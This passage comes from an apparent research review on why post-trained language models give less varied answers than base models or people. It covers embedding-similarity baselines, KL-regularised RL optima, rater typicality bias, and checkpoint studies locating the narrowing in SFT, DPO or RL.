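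Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on the same answers and found 4, 5 and 42 groups. Some coarser settings gave exactly two. Because the counts vary this much, they are weak evidence for any particular number of ideas, including two.

Reading the answers is more informative. Claude Fable 5 recorded what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. A separate instance relabelled 100 answers from each pool without seeing the first labels. The two instances agreed on whether a river was present for all 100 new answers and for 98 of the 100 original ones.

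The river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers and 80.5% of the new ones. The weaver, supposedly the centre of the second cluster, appeared in 3.3% of the original answers and 13.6% of the new ones. These original answers come from the 43 shared models, all open-weight, rather than the exact set of 25 in the published plot.

Some of the variety in the new answers comes from models listing several metaphors. Of the 750 answers, 132 did this, and 26 of the 37 things time was compared to appeared only in these lists. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of answers was 1.86. So the correction removes the second cluster, but the answers to this prompt are still more concentrated than two equal clusters would be.

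Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it had the highest within-model similarity of the twelve metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose before collecting any data. When they labelled a sample of answers by idea, the most common idea made up 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. Their original paper acknowledged that the division into river and weaver may be too simple, and that embeddings may miss some of the variety in creative answers.

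Two findings still hold after the re-examination. Models mostly use one metaphor for time but sometimes use rarer ones, and answers to the same prompt are more alike than answers with different ideas. Neither study measured how this compares with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use them.

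### Measuring people as well

Davey and colleagues avoided that problem by using an existing collection of volunteer-written chats in which several people had answered the same prompt. They gave 390 of these prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 open-weight models and used the same embedding model as the original Hivemind study.

| Two answers to the same prompt, from | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked twice | 0.857 |
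| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because nobody asked the same person twice. The gap between them is 0.093, less than half the 0.200 gap between one model's repeated answers and those of different people. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque, where the people were more alike.

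Each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were four times as long as people's. Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length by cutting every answer to 500 characters. This barely changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and people's answers, which went from 0.143 to 0.134 when measured with a second embedding model. They didn't repeat the check for different models, so length may still explain part of the 0.093.

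Thennal D K and Hatzel used a design that needs no threshold. A judge reads one story and decides which of two others has the more similar narrative. If it makes no difference who wrote the stories, each candidate should win 50% of the time, which is the baseline. The human stories came from a Reddit forum where people write from a shared prompt, and ten models wrote stories from the same prompts. To limit copying, the researchers used pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other.

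Human judges found a story by one model more similar to another model's story than to a person's 91% of the time. When they started with a person's story, they still found a model's story more similar than another person's 73% of the time, although this figure comes from only 11 comparisons. In a much larger automated comparison, the other person's story was more similar only 31% of the time. This suggests that models write stories near the middle of what people write, while people's stories vary widely around that middle. The human stories each had at least 100 upvotes, so they may differ from what people write in general.

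Comparing models with people can give different results depending on which kind of variety is measured. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and models answered a survey question about how drone operators should handle their data. The models' answers had a mean similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for people's answers. But the typical model answer mentioned four themes, while the typical human answer mentioned one. The models' answers may look alike partly because each covers many of the same themes.

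*emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human-written essays with a similar number written by models on the same topics. The mean distance in meaning was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the mean distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The similar distances in meaning don't rule out narrowing, because both sets mix essays on many topics, and the differences between topics could hide repetition within one.

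Embedding scores also match human judgement only loosely. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with the embedding similarity of whole answers and at 0.61 with scores from a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 got only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

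### Comparing models with one another

Someone who wants to know whether a second model adds variety can use within-model repetition as the baseline. Qiu and colleagues did this for 18 models and 279 prompts, with the score

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the mean distance between one model's answers to a prompt, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between different models' answers to it, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers drawn at random from all models and prompts. $N$ is 1 if different models' answers are as alike as one model's repeated answers, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs.

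For embeddings, the distance was 0.101 between answers from one model, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.895 between random pairs, which gives an $N$ of 0.905. Different models' answers were still 1.7 times as far apart as one model's, even though an $N$ this high suggests near-total agreement. $N$ is high mainly because random pairs, most of which answer unrelated prompts, are so far apart. The easy baseline therefore still affects the result, and reporting all three distances is safer. The models differed much more in form than in meaning, with an $N$ of only 0.115 for how answers open.

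The within-model baseline can change. Qiu and colleagues studied 15 models released from 2024 to 2026 and found that models became more repetitive on most of the measures that changed, while the distance between different models mostly grew. If models repeat themselves more, $N$ falls even when the distance between models stays the same.

### A rule for choosing

A good baseline differs from the measured answers only in the feature being studied. It should use the same prompts, measure and number of runs, and its answers should be of similar length.

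- To find out whether a model repeats ideas, compare its answers with answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.
- To find out whether a second model adds variety, compare the two models' answers with repeated answers from each.
- To find out what post-training changed, use the base model, and remove incoherent answers first.
- To find out whether models are narrower than people, compare one answer from each of several models with one answer from each of several people.
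- To test random choice, use the distribution that the prompt asks for.

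## Why training concentrates answers

Post-trained models often give less varied answers than their base models, as Olmo 3 does on story prompts. In reinforcement learning, the quantity that training maximises explains much of this loss of variety.

### Rewards, and a penalty for moving away

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise the average reward $R(y)$ that its answers $y$ earn. If nothing else mattered, the best possible model would give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if another answer scored almost as well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, or reference model. If the model in training gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the reference model gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the objective is

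$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give each answer with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that $\beta$ determines how much extra reward justifies moving a given distance from the starting model.

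The distribution that maximises $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for $R(y)$ and put the result into $J$. The terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $J$ is highest there.

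The optimum thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the rescaling cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\exp\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives two answers equally often. If the reward for one is 0.5 higher than for the other, the last factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the even split becomes about 99% to 1%. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1, so a split of 60% to 40% stays the same whatever the value of $\beta$.

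*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that such a penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer keeps a probability above zero. If one of two answers had a 99% probability, fifty runs would still all return that answer about 61% of the time.

### A concentrated target

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that, under common settings, a model's outputs would have little variety even if training solved this problem perfectly.

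One such setting is a weak penalty combined with rewards that differ. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about $10^{43}$. Learned reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so a difference too small to matter to any reader can determine which answer the model keeps giving.

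The other setting has equal rewards but unequal starting probabilities. This is common in RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1. If the reference model gives one correct answer fifteen times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio for any value of $\beta$.

The strength of the penalty matters when the rarer answer also earns more. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 1 started out about 6.7 times less likely than an answer with a reward of 0.75. The formula makes them equally likely when

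$$\beta = \frac{1 - 0.75}{\ln 6.7} \approx 0.13$$

and the simulated model did switch its preference between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

More computing power or a better algorithm can't fix this, because it only brings the model closer to a target that is already concentrated. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target. They picked a good answer $z$ that has high probability under the reference model, and gave every other good answer $y$ the reward of $z$ plus $\beta \ln(\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The added term cancels the difference in probability between $z$ and $y$ under the reference model, so the optimal model gives all good answers equally often.

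They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up producing a single number. With the adjusted rewards, many runs kept producing both numbers nearly equally often.

The collapse under ordinary rewards is greater than the formula predicts. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimal model would have produced them in the same proportions as the starting model. Instead, most runs ended up producing only 1, which the starting model favoured.

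A likely reason is that training favors correct answers that are already common. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model has one adjustable score per answer. Each step changes an answer's score in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose the model outputs 1 in 54% of runs, 2 in 36%, and a wrongly formatted answer in the other 10%. If 1 and 2 are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while a wrong format earns 0, the average reward is 0.9. The score for 1 then rises by 0.054 units and the score for 2 by only 0.036, so 1 becomes even more common relative to 2. Chance adds to the imbalance because each step uses only a small sample of answers.

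The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting proportions, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small. Some developers leave it out. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a public training run of OLMo-2-7B with $\beta = 0$. Without a penalty, a model that always outputs 1 does exactly as well as one that outputs 1 in 60% of runs, so nothing restores the lost answer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds that variety keeps falling in planning tasks without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy.

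The measured effect was much smaller on more ordinary requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot queries with a learned reward model, then counted the distinct kinds of answer among ten replies to each test prompt. The average was 4.01 before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard algorithms, with standard errors of about 0.25. The starting model may already have been narrow, or training may have stopped well short of the optimum. We therefore can't tell from the optimum alone how far a particular training run has moved towards it.

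### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. For a model $\pi$ and a target $p$, the reverse divergence is $\sum \pi \ln(\pi/p)$ and the forward divergence is $\sum p \ln(p/\pi)$. Reverse KL is a popular explanation for narrowing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the root cause in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. They argue that reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which makes a model settle on one peak of the target, whereas forward KL would make it cover them all.

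This idea comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple to match the target. Suppose the target has two separate humps and we can fit only a single bell curve. Reverse KL heavily penalises probability where the target has almost none, so the best curve sits on one hump. Forward KL penalises missing any part of the target, so the best curve stretches over both. But a language model is flexible enough to form two humps. If it matches the target exactly, both divergences are zero, as GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate with a flexible distribution. If the target has only one hump, matching it gives one hump under either divergence.

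Li and colleagues' derivation supports this. Without a term that rewards variety, their target shrinks to the single highest-scoring answer, so even a model that covers the whole target gives only one answer. Their method scored 43.9% on a set of optimisation puzzles, against 40.1% for GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm. This improvement is weak evidence about KL direction, because the method also introduces a new target that gives some probability to every answer in a sampled group, and fits it by squared error instead of forward KL.

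Direction does have some effect. If developers use forward KL for the penalty, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 0.5, an even split becomes 91 to 9, compared with 99 to 1 for reverse KL. With $\beta = 0.001$ it becomes 99.9 to 0.1, which is narrow by any standard. Equal rewards again leave 60 to 40 unchanged. This fits the experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), where training with reverse KL produced one style of solution and training with forward KL produced several.

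GRPO is also a poor example of the harm done by reverse KL. Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* that GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty equals the reverse divergence on average but has the gradient of the forward divergence. Training follows the gradient, so many GRPO models that narrowed were in effect trained with a forward penalty.

### When raters prefer the familiar

Equal rewards preserve the starting proportions, but raters may not reward equally good answers equally. Zhang and colleagues model typicality bias by splitting the reward into two main parts:

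$$R(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt. They use an answer's probability under the base model as a measure of how familiar the text is. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

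The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 5, and a split of 60 to 40 under the base model becomes $0.6^5$ to $0.4^5$, or about 88 to 12. This has the same form as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the most likely of them under the base model should also be the most likely under the trained model.

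Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of $\alpha$ fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

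They also tested four other preference datasets with five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker, because the comparison didn't control for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

The HelpSteer result shows that raters prefer typical text, but answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in quality. If typical text is often clearer, some of the measured $\alpha$ reflects a real advantage rather than bias.

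The size of the effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 for the average corresponds to 0.0057 for the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is then 1.06 instead of 6.7, and a 60 to 40 split becomes only about 61 to 39. With $\beta = 0.001$, the exponent is 6.7. The ratings therefore support the direction of the effect, but its strength depends on the length of the answers and on $\beta$, which developers choose.

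Typicality bias can't directly explain narrowing in RLVR, where a program checks the answers and doesn't score familiar text higher. It does help explain why asking a model for several answers with probabilities can restore variety, since the model still assigns some probability to rarer answers.

### Learning from too few examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, without a reward. For a prompt $x$ with an example answer $y$, it lowers the loss $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$, which is smallest when the model gives $y$ with probability 1. A dataset with one joke per prompt therefore doesn't show that other jokes would also have been acceptable. The model can still learn to vary if a thousand similar prompts come with a thousand different jokes, because it can't easily tell the prompts apart. But it learns to give a narrow range of jokes if the jokes repeat, or if it sees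 the same examples often enough to memorise them.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning on samples from a distribution minimises the forward divergence from it. Minimising divergence in this direction supposedly protects variety, but it can only make a model cover the variety in its examples.

Many training examples come from other models, called teachers. A model trained on them, called a student, gives each answer as often as its teachers do on average if it copies them perfectly. If one teacher names *oak* in 95% of runs and another in 85%, a student trained equally on both will name it in 90%. More examples from the same teachers make the copy more accurate but no more varied.

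Selecting the best outputs narrows the examples further. Suppose a model tells a familiar joke 60% of the time and an unusual one 40% of the time, and raters give top marks to 30% of the familiar jokes and 20% of the unusual ones. If developers train the next model only on jokes with top marks, the split becomes 69 to 31. After another round, it becomes 77 to 23. This could be how text-davinci-002, trained partly on top-rated outputs, became narrow without RLHF. Whether this explanation is right depends on what was in the examples, which developers rarely publish.

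### One strategy among several correct ones

A mathematical problem may have one correct answer but several good methods, such as algebra or a geometric argument. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) develops a theory of how RLVR can leave a model with only one of these methods.

They define a strategy by how solutions respond to training. If $U_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of solution $i$, then a small training step that rewards solution $j$ changes the log-probability of solution $i$ in proportion to

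$$K_{ij} = U_i^\top U_j$$

Two solutions belong to the same strategy if $K_{ij}$ is positive and both respond in nearly the same way to training steps on every other solution examined. This definition doesn't use mathematical content, so Huang and colleagues compared it with recognisable methods. They had another model label the methods used in correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Solutions with the same method strengthened each other much more than solutions with different methods, which often weakened or had little effect on each other.

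The paper's main theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants. It assumes long solutions, a small learning rate and a model that is neither always right nor always wrong. Under these conditions, after an initial period of training, the model is very likely to assign nearly all the probability for a question to one strategy.

A fixed KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Every correct solution earns 1, but strategies can succeed at different rates, so their average rewards can differ. If one method works 90% of the time and another 70%, the gap is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the earlier formula turns an even split into 88 to 12, and with a much smaller $\beta$ the second method has almost no probability. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that once the gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the best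 one.

Huang and colleagues also argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate over a varied set of questions, so continued narrowing should eventually lower its accuracy, even if the methods it drops are worse ones. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy often rose and then fell abruptly. This happened under five training recipes, including two with a divergence penalty. Particular methods also became harder to obtain by prompting, which suggests that the models had lost ability and not just changed their preferences.

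They then trained models on four suggested methods per question and added a balancing term that stops any one method from growing much faster than the rest. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe. Adding the suggested methods to GRPO without the balancing term left its score at 43.3%, so the term appears to matter.

Not every result followed the pattern. The theory does not require accuracy to collapse on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because it assumes varied answers and each question has only four options. Some runs may also avoid collapse by chance, which is consistent with the theorem. The theory explains little about jokes or stories, which no program can mark as correct.

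### Why models from different companies agree

Sharpening can push two companies' models towards different answers unless they already favour the same one. Base models learn from overlapping web text, so they may share weak preferences, which training then strengthens. If two models choose between the same two answers with the same 60-to-40 split, they agree in 52% of paired runs. Sharpening with an exponent of 5 turns both splits into 88 to 12 and raises agreement to 79%. The HelpSteer estimates fit this explanation, since base models from two developers gave similar values of $\alpha$.

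The models' favourite answers in the One-Word Census were usually not the most common English words. Shared web text could still be the cause, because a word can be rare overall but common as a reply to a particular question. People asked for their favourite word, for example, may well write *serendipity* more often than they otherwise would. The name Elias appearing in so many stories, or a single model favouring *gouda*, is harder to explain by web text.

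Shared teacher models could explain both the agreement and the exceptions, since student models copy their teachers' oddities as well as their common answers. So could preference datasets that several companies use, or chatbot text in the web data. If overlapping web text is enough to explain the pattern, base models from different companies should already favour the same answer, only less strongly. If teachers are responsible, the shared answer should become common during supervised fine-tuning, even in models whose base version preferred something else.

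## Finding the training stage responsible

Some developers publish a model's checkpoints, which are copies saved at the end of each training stage. Researchers can ask every checkpoint the same questions, with the same settings and number of runs, and compare how varied the answers are. If variety drops sharply between two checkpoints, the stage between them is the likely cause.

Early work suggested that reinforcement learning causes the narrowing. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, both when it answers one prompt repeatedly and across different prompts. Most newer checkpoint studies found the largest drop in variety earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, though one attributes it to DPO.

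### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. One checkpoint was the base model, and the others came from three training routes:

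- *Think* models (three checkpoints) reason in writing before they answer. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- *Instruct* models (three checkpoints) answer directly. This route starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and repeats SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and reinforcement learning follow here too.
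- *RL-Zero* models (six checkpoints) come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance and averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
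| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct are trained with the same three methods and end up about equally narrow, but they lose their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think's SFT examples come from two teachers and are narrow, so Think loses most of its variety at SFT and little is left for DPO to remove.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because Instruct's examples also leave out the reasoning and add tool use. Instruct also starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, so its 38% loss is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The second round restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed.

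RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model much, even without a KL penalty. But the RL-Zero models also improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. They may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

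A base model makes many mistakes, and different mistakes count as variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the distance between answers twice on six tasks where correctness can be checked, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If training lowered the first distance by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, about 60% of the lost variety would come from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest from removing errors.

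The share that was real narrowing differed greatly between tasks:

- 83% on IFEval, which tests instructions such as a required length or format
- 57% to 64% on mathematics
- 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems
- less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was therefore in wrong programs. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had an effective number of 1.7, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the trained models across the checkable tasks other than IFEval. The true gap is probably larger, because the base model had only about half as many correct answers to count, which tends to lower its figure.

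Stories and opinions can't be split this way, because no program can check whether they are correct. The base model's stories were much more varied, but a judge model preferred the Think and Instruct stories more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

### Turning off visible reasoning

The Think models might give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. They compared only the final answers, with and without reasoning.

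Switching to direct answers lowered accuracy on all six checkable tasks but left variety about the same on most of the 15 tasks. The distance rose by only about 0.01 on questions about contested values and 0.05 on stories, though the gap to the base model was more than 0.3 on both. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training has built the narrowing into the model's weights, so answering directly can't undo it.

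Their detailed figures show that variety recovered on all three summarisation tasks, although they write that it didn't recover on any task. On summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. On one set of news articles, a judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 48% less often. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of poor summaries.

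Turning reasoning off had a clearer effect in the One-Word Census. Parikh found that average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits among models that allow reasoning to be turned off. This is compatible with the Olmo result, because a model can have high surprisal while giving the same unusual answer every time.

### The evidence against DPO

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the narrowing to DPO. The paper is mainly about how repeated answers mislead people about a model's uncertainty, but it also includes two comparisons of training stages. The first follows Mistral-7B through SFT and DPO to the chatbot Zephyr. Each checkpoint gave ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A program then grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters.

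| Checkpoint | Questions with all ten answers in one group | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |

Liu's conclusion is based on the first column of figures, which rises more at DPO than at SFT. But these percentages represent 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200. The mean number of groups, which uses all the questions, fell by about 0.6 at each stage, so by that measure SFT and DPO were equally responsible.

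The second comparison follows Llama 3.1 8B through the training of Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute. It shows little narrowing. No question had all ten answers in one group after SFT, and one did after DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu takes this to mean that the amount of narrowing depends on the training recipe.

### The evidence for supervised fine-tuning

Parikh gave the 96 one-word questions from the census to the checkpoints of three open models, with 20 runs per question. The largest change came at SFT in all three. For the largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the results were:

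| Checkpoint | Surprisal (bits) | Answers matching the panel's modal answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.88 | 23% | 9.1 |
| After SFT | 2.44 | 54% | 2.5 |
| After DPO | 2.18 | 58% | 2.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% | 2.1 |

The last column converts Parikh's average entropies into effective numbers. The base model's figures are probably too high because it doesn't always answer the question, so part of the first step is learning to answer.

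In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied how much the wording of a reply affects random choices. They gave fifteen tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, to checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They started each reply with one of 100 openings, including "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

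The base models favoured different numbers after different openings. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and the models' choices closely matched what the base model had produced after one of the openings. DPO and reinforcement learning mostly concentrated the choices further on the same few numbers. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed. However, they identified the seed afterwards by picking the best match among 100 candidates, which makes a close match easier to find. The account also worked less well for integers from 1 to 500, where later training didn't concentrate the choices on the seed's main numbers.

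### Where the favourite answers come from

Parikh also tested whether base models already favour the shared answers, as the web-text explanation predicts. The test measured the probabilities that base models gave to the panel's top answers, about six per question. The base models ranked the modal answer first on 56% to 68% of questions, compared with 17% expected by chance. OLMo 3.1 32B ranked it first on 68% of questions both before and after SFT, but SFT strengthened the preference, raising the modal answer's share of the probability among these candidates from 44% to 58%.

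*Serendipity* is an exception. When asked to pick a word, the 32B base model never gave it in 199 valid answers. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but a made-up random-word tool in the tool-use examples returns it more often than any other word. Those examples may be the source, though Parikh didn't retrain the model without them to check.

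In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) changed the training data by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics or images they planned to test. The model learned the format "X is a Y" and already used some images more often than others, such as a river for time. The most common image for each topic made up 39% of its metaphors, averaged over five topics.

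They then added one new metaphor per topic to the training data:

- When it used the model's existing favourite image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic.
- When it used the sixth most common image, the image reached only 1% to 12%.
- When it used an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't pick it up.

SFT can introduce a preference, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify one. In their own follow-up, the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the data. Commercial training sets contain millions of examples, so an answer could easily recur that often.

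Base models can also narrow without further training. Llama's base model completed "Here is a metaphor about time" in many ways, but when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors used a river. With the same opening, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 preferred a thief, at 85% and 76%. This shows that a narrow way of answering already exists in base models. They may have learned it from chatbot replies in recent web text, which often start this way, rather than from human writing.

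### Why the studies disagree

Three of the studies tested Tülu 3 8B, so differences between them can't come from the model's training.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of answers to open-ended queries (Fortier and colleagues) | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Effective number of one-word answers (Parikh) | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Mean number of groups among ten answers (Liu) | 9.02 | not measured | 9.31 |

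Fortier and colleagues found much narrower answers after DPO, while the other two studies found little change or slightly more variety. This may be because Fortier and colleagues compared full-length answers. DPO may have made these more alike in structure and style, which one-word answers can't show. Liu compared short answers by their wording, a measure that depends heavily on length. When Liu raised the answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens for another model, Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with all answers in one group fell from 32% to 8%.

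Fortier and colleagues describe the changes after SFT as modest, but this fits Olmo better than Tülu. DPO reduced the remaining distance between answers by about a third in both sizes of Tülu and by about 15% in the two Olmo models. The comparison left out base models, so it shows that answers are already similar after SFT but not how much SFT contributed to that similarity.

The choice of task matters as well. These are the losses on the Instruct route, calculated from the distances that Karouzos and colleagues report for each task:

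| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested values (PRISM) | −65% | −11% | −1% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −49% | −9% | −4% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7% | −48% | −12% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −9% | −63% | −3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39% | +21% | −37% |

On TruthfulQA, the test that Liu used, DPO caused most of the loss of variety on this route, but SFT removed 66% of the variety on the Think route. So no single stage is responsible in every model and on every task. For stories and contested values, where people are most likely to want variety, SFT caused the largest loss on both routes.

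### The effect of chat templates

A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around a user's message to show who is speaking. Chatbots are trained with these markers throughout post-training, but base models are normally trained without them. Comparing the two therefore usually changes the prompt format as well as the model.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the chat template alone. They gave five trained models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of story completions, the embedding distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. The effect also appeared in a version of Tülu 3 that had gone through SFT only, so it doesn't require preference training.

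Replacing the template's special markers with plain labels for the user and assistant recovered only part of the variety. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. The template seems to cue the assistant's usual way of answering, much as "Sure! Happy to help." does in a base model's prompt.

Leaving the template out can lower accuracy if the model was trained with it. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 24%. When they both fine-tuned and ran the model without any markers, it scored 44% and gave more varied answers than the template version on eight of the nine tasks. This suggests that the markers themselves cause some of the narrowing, though the result comes from one small model.

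### Small open models and closed large ones

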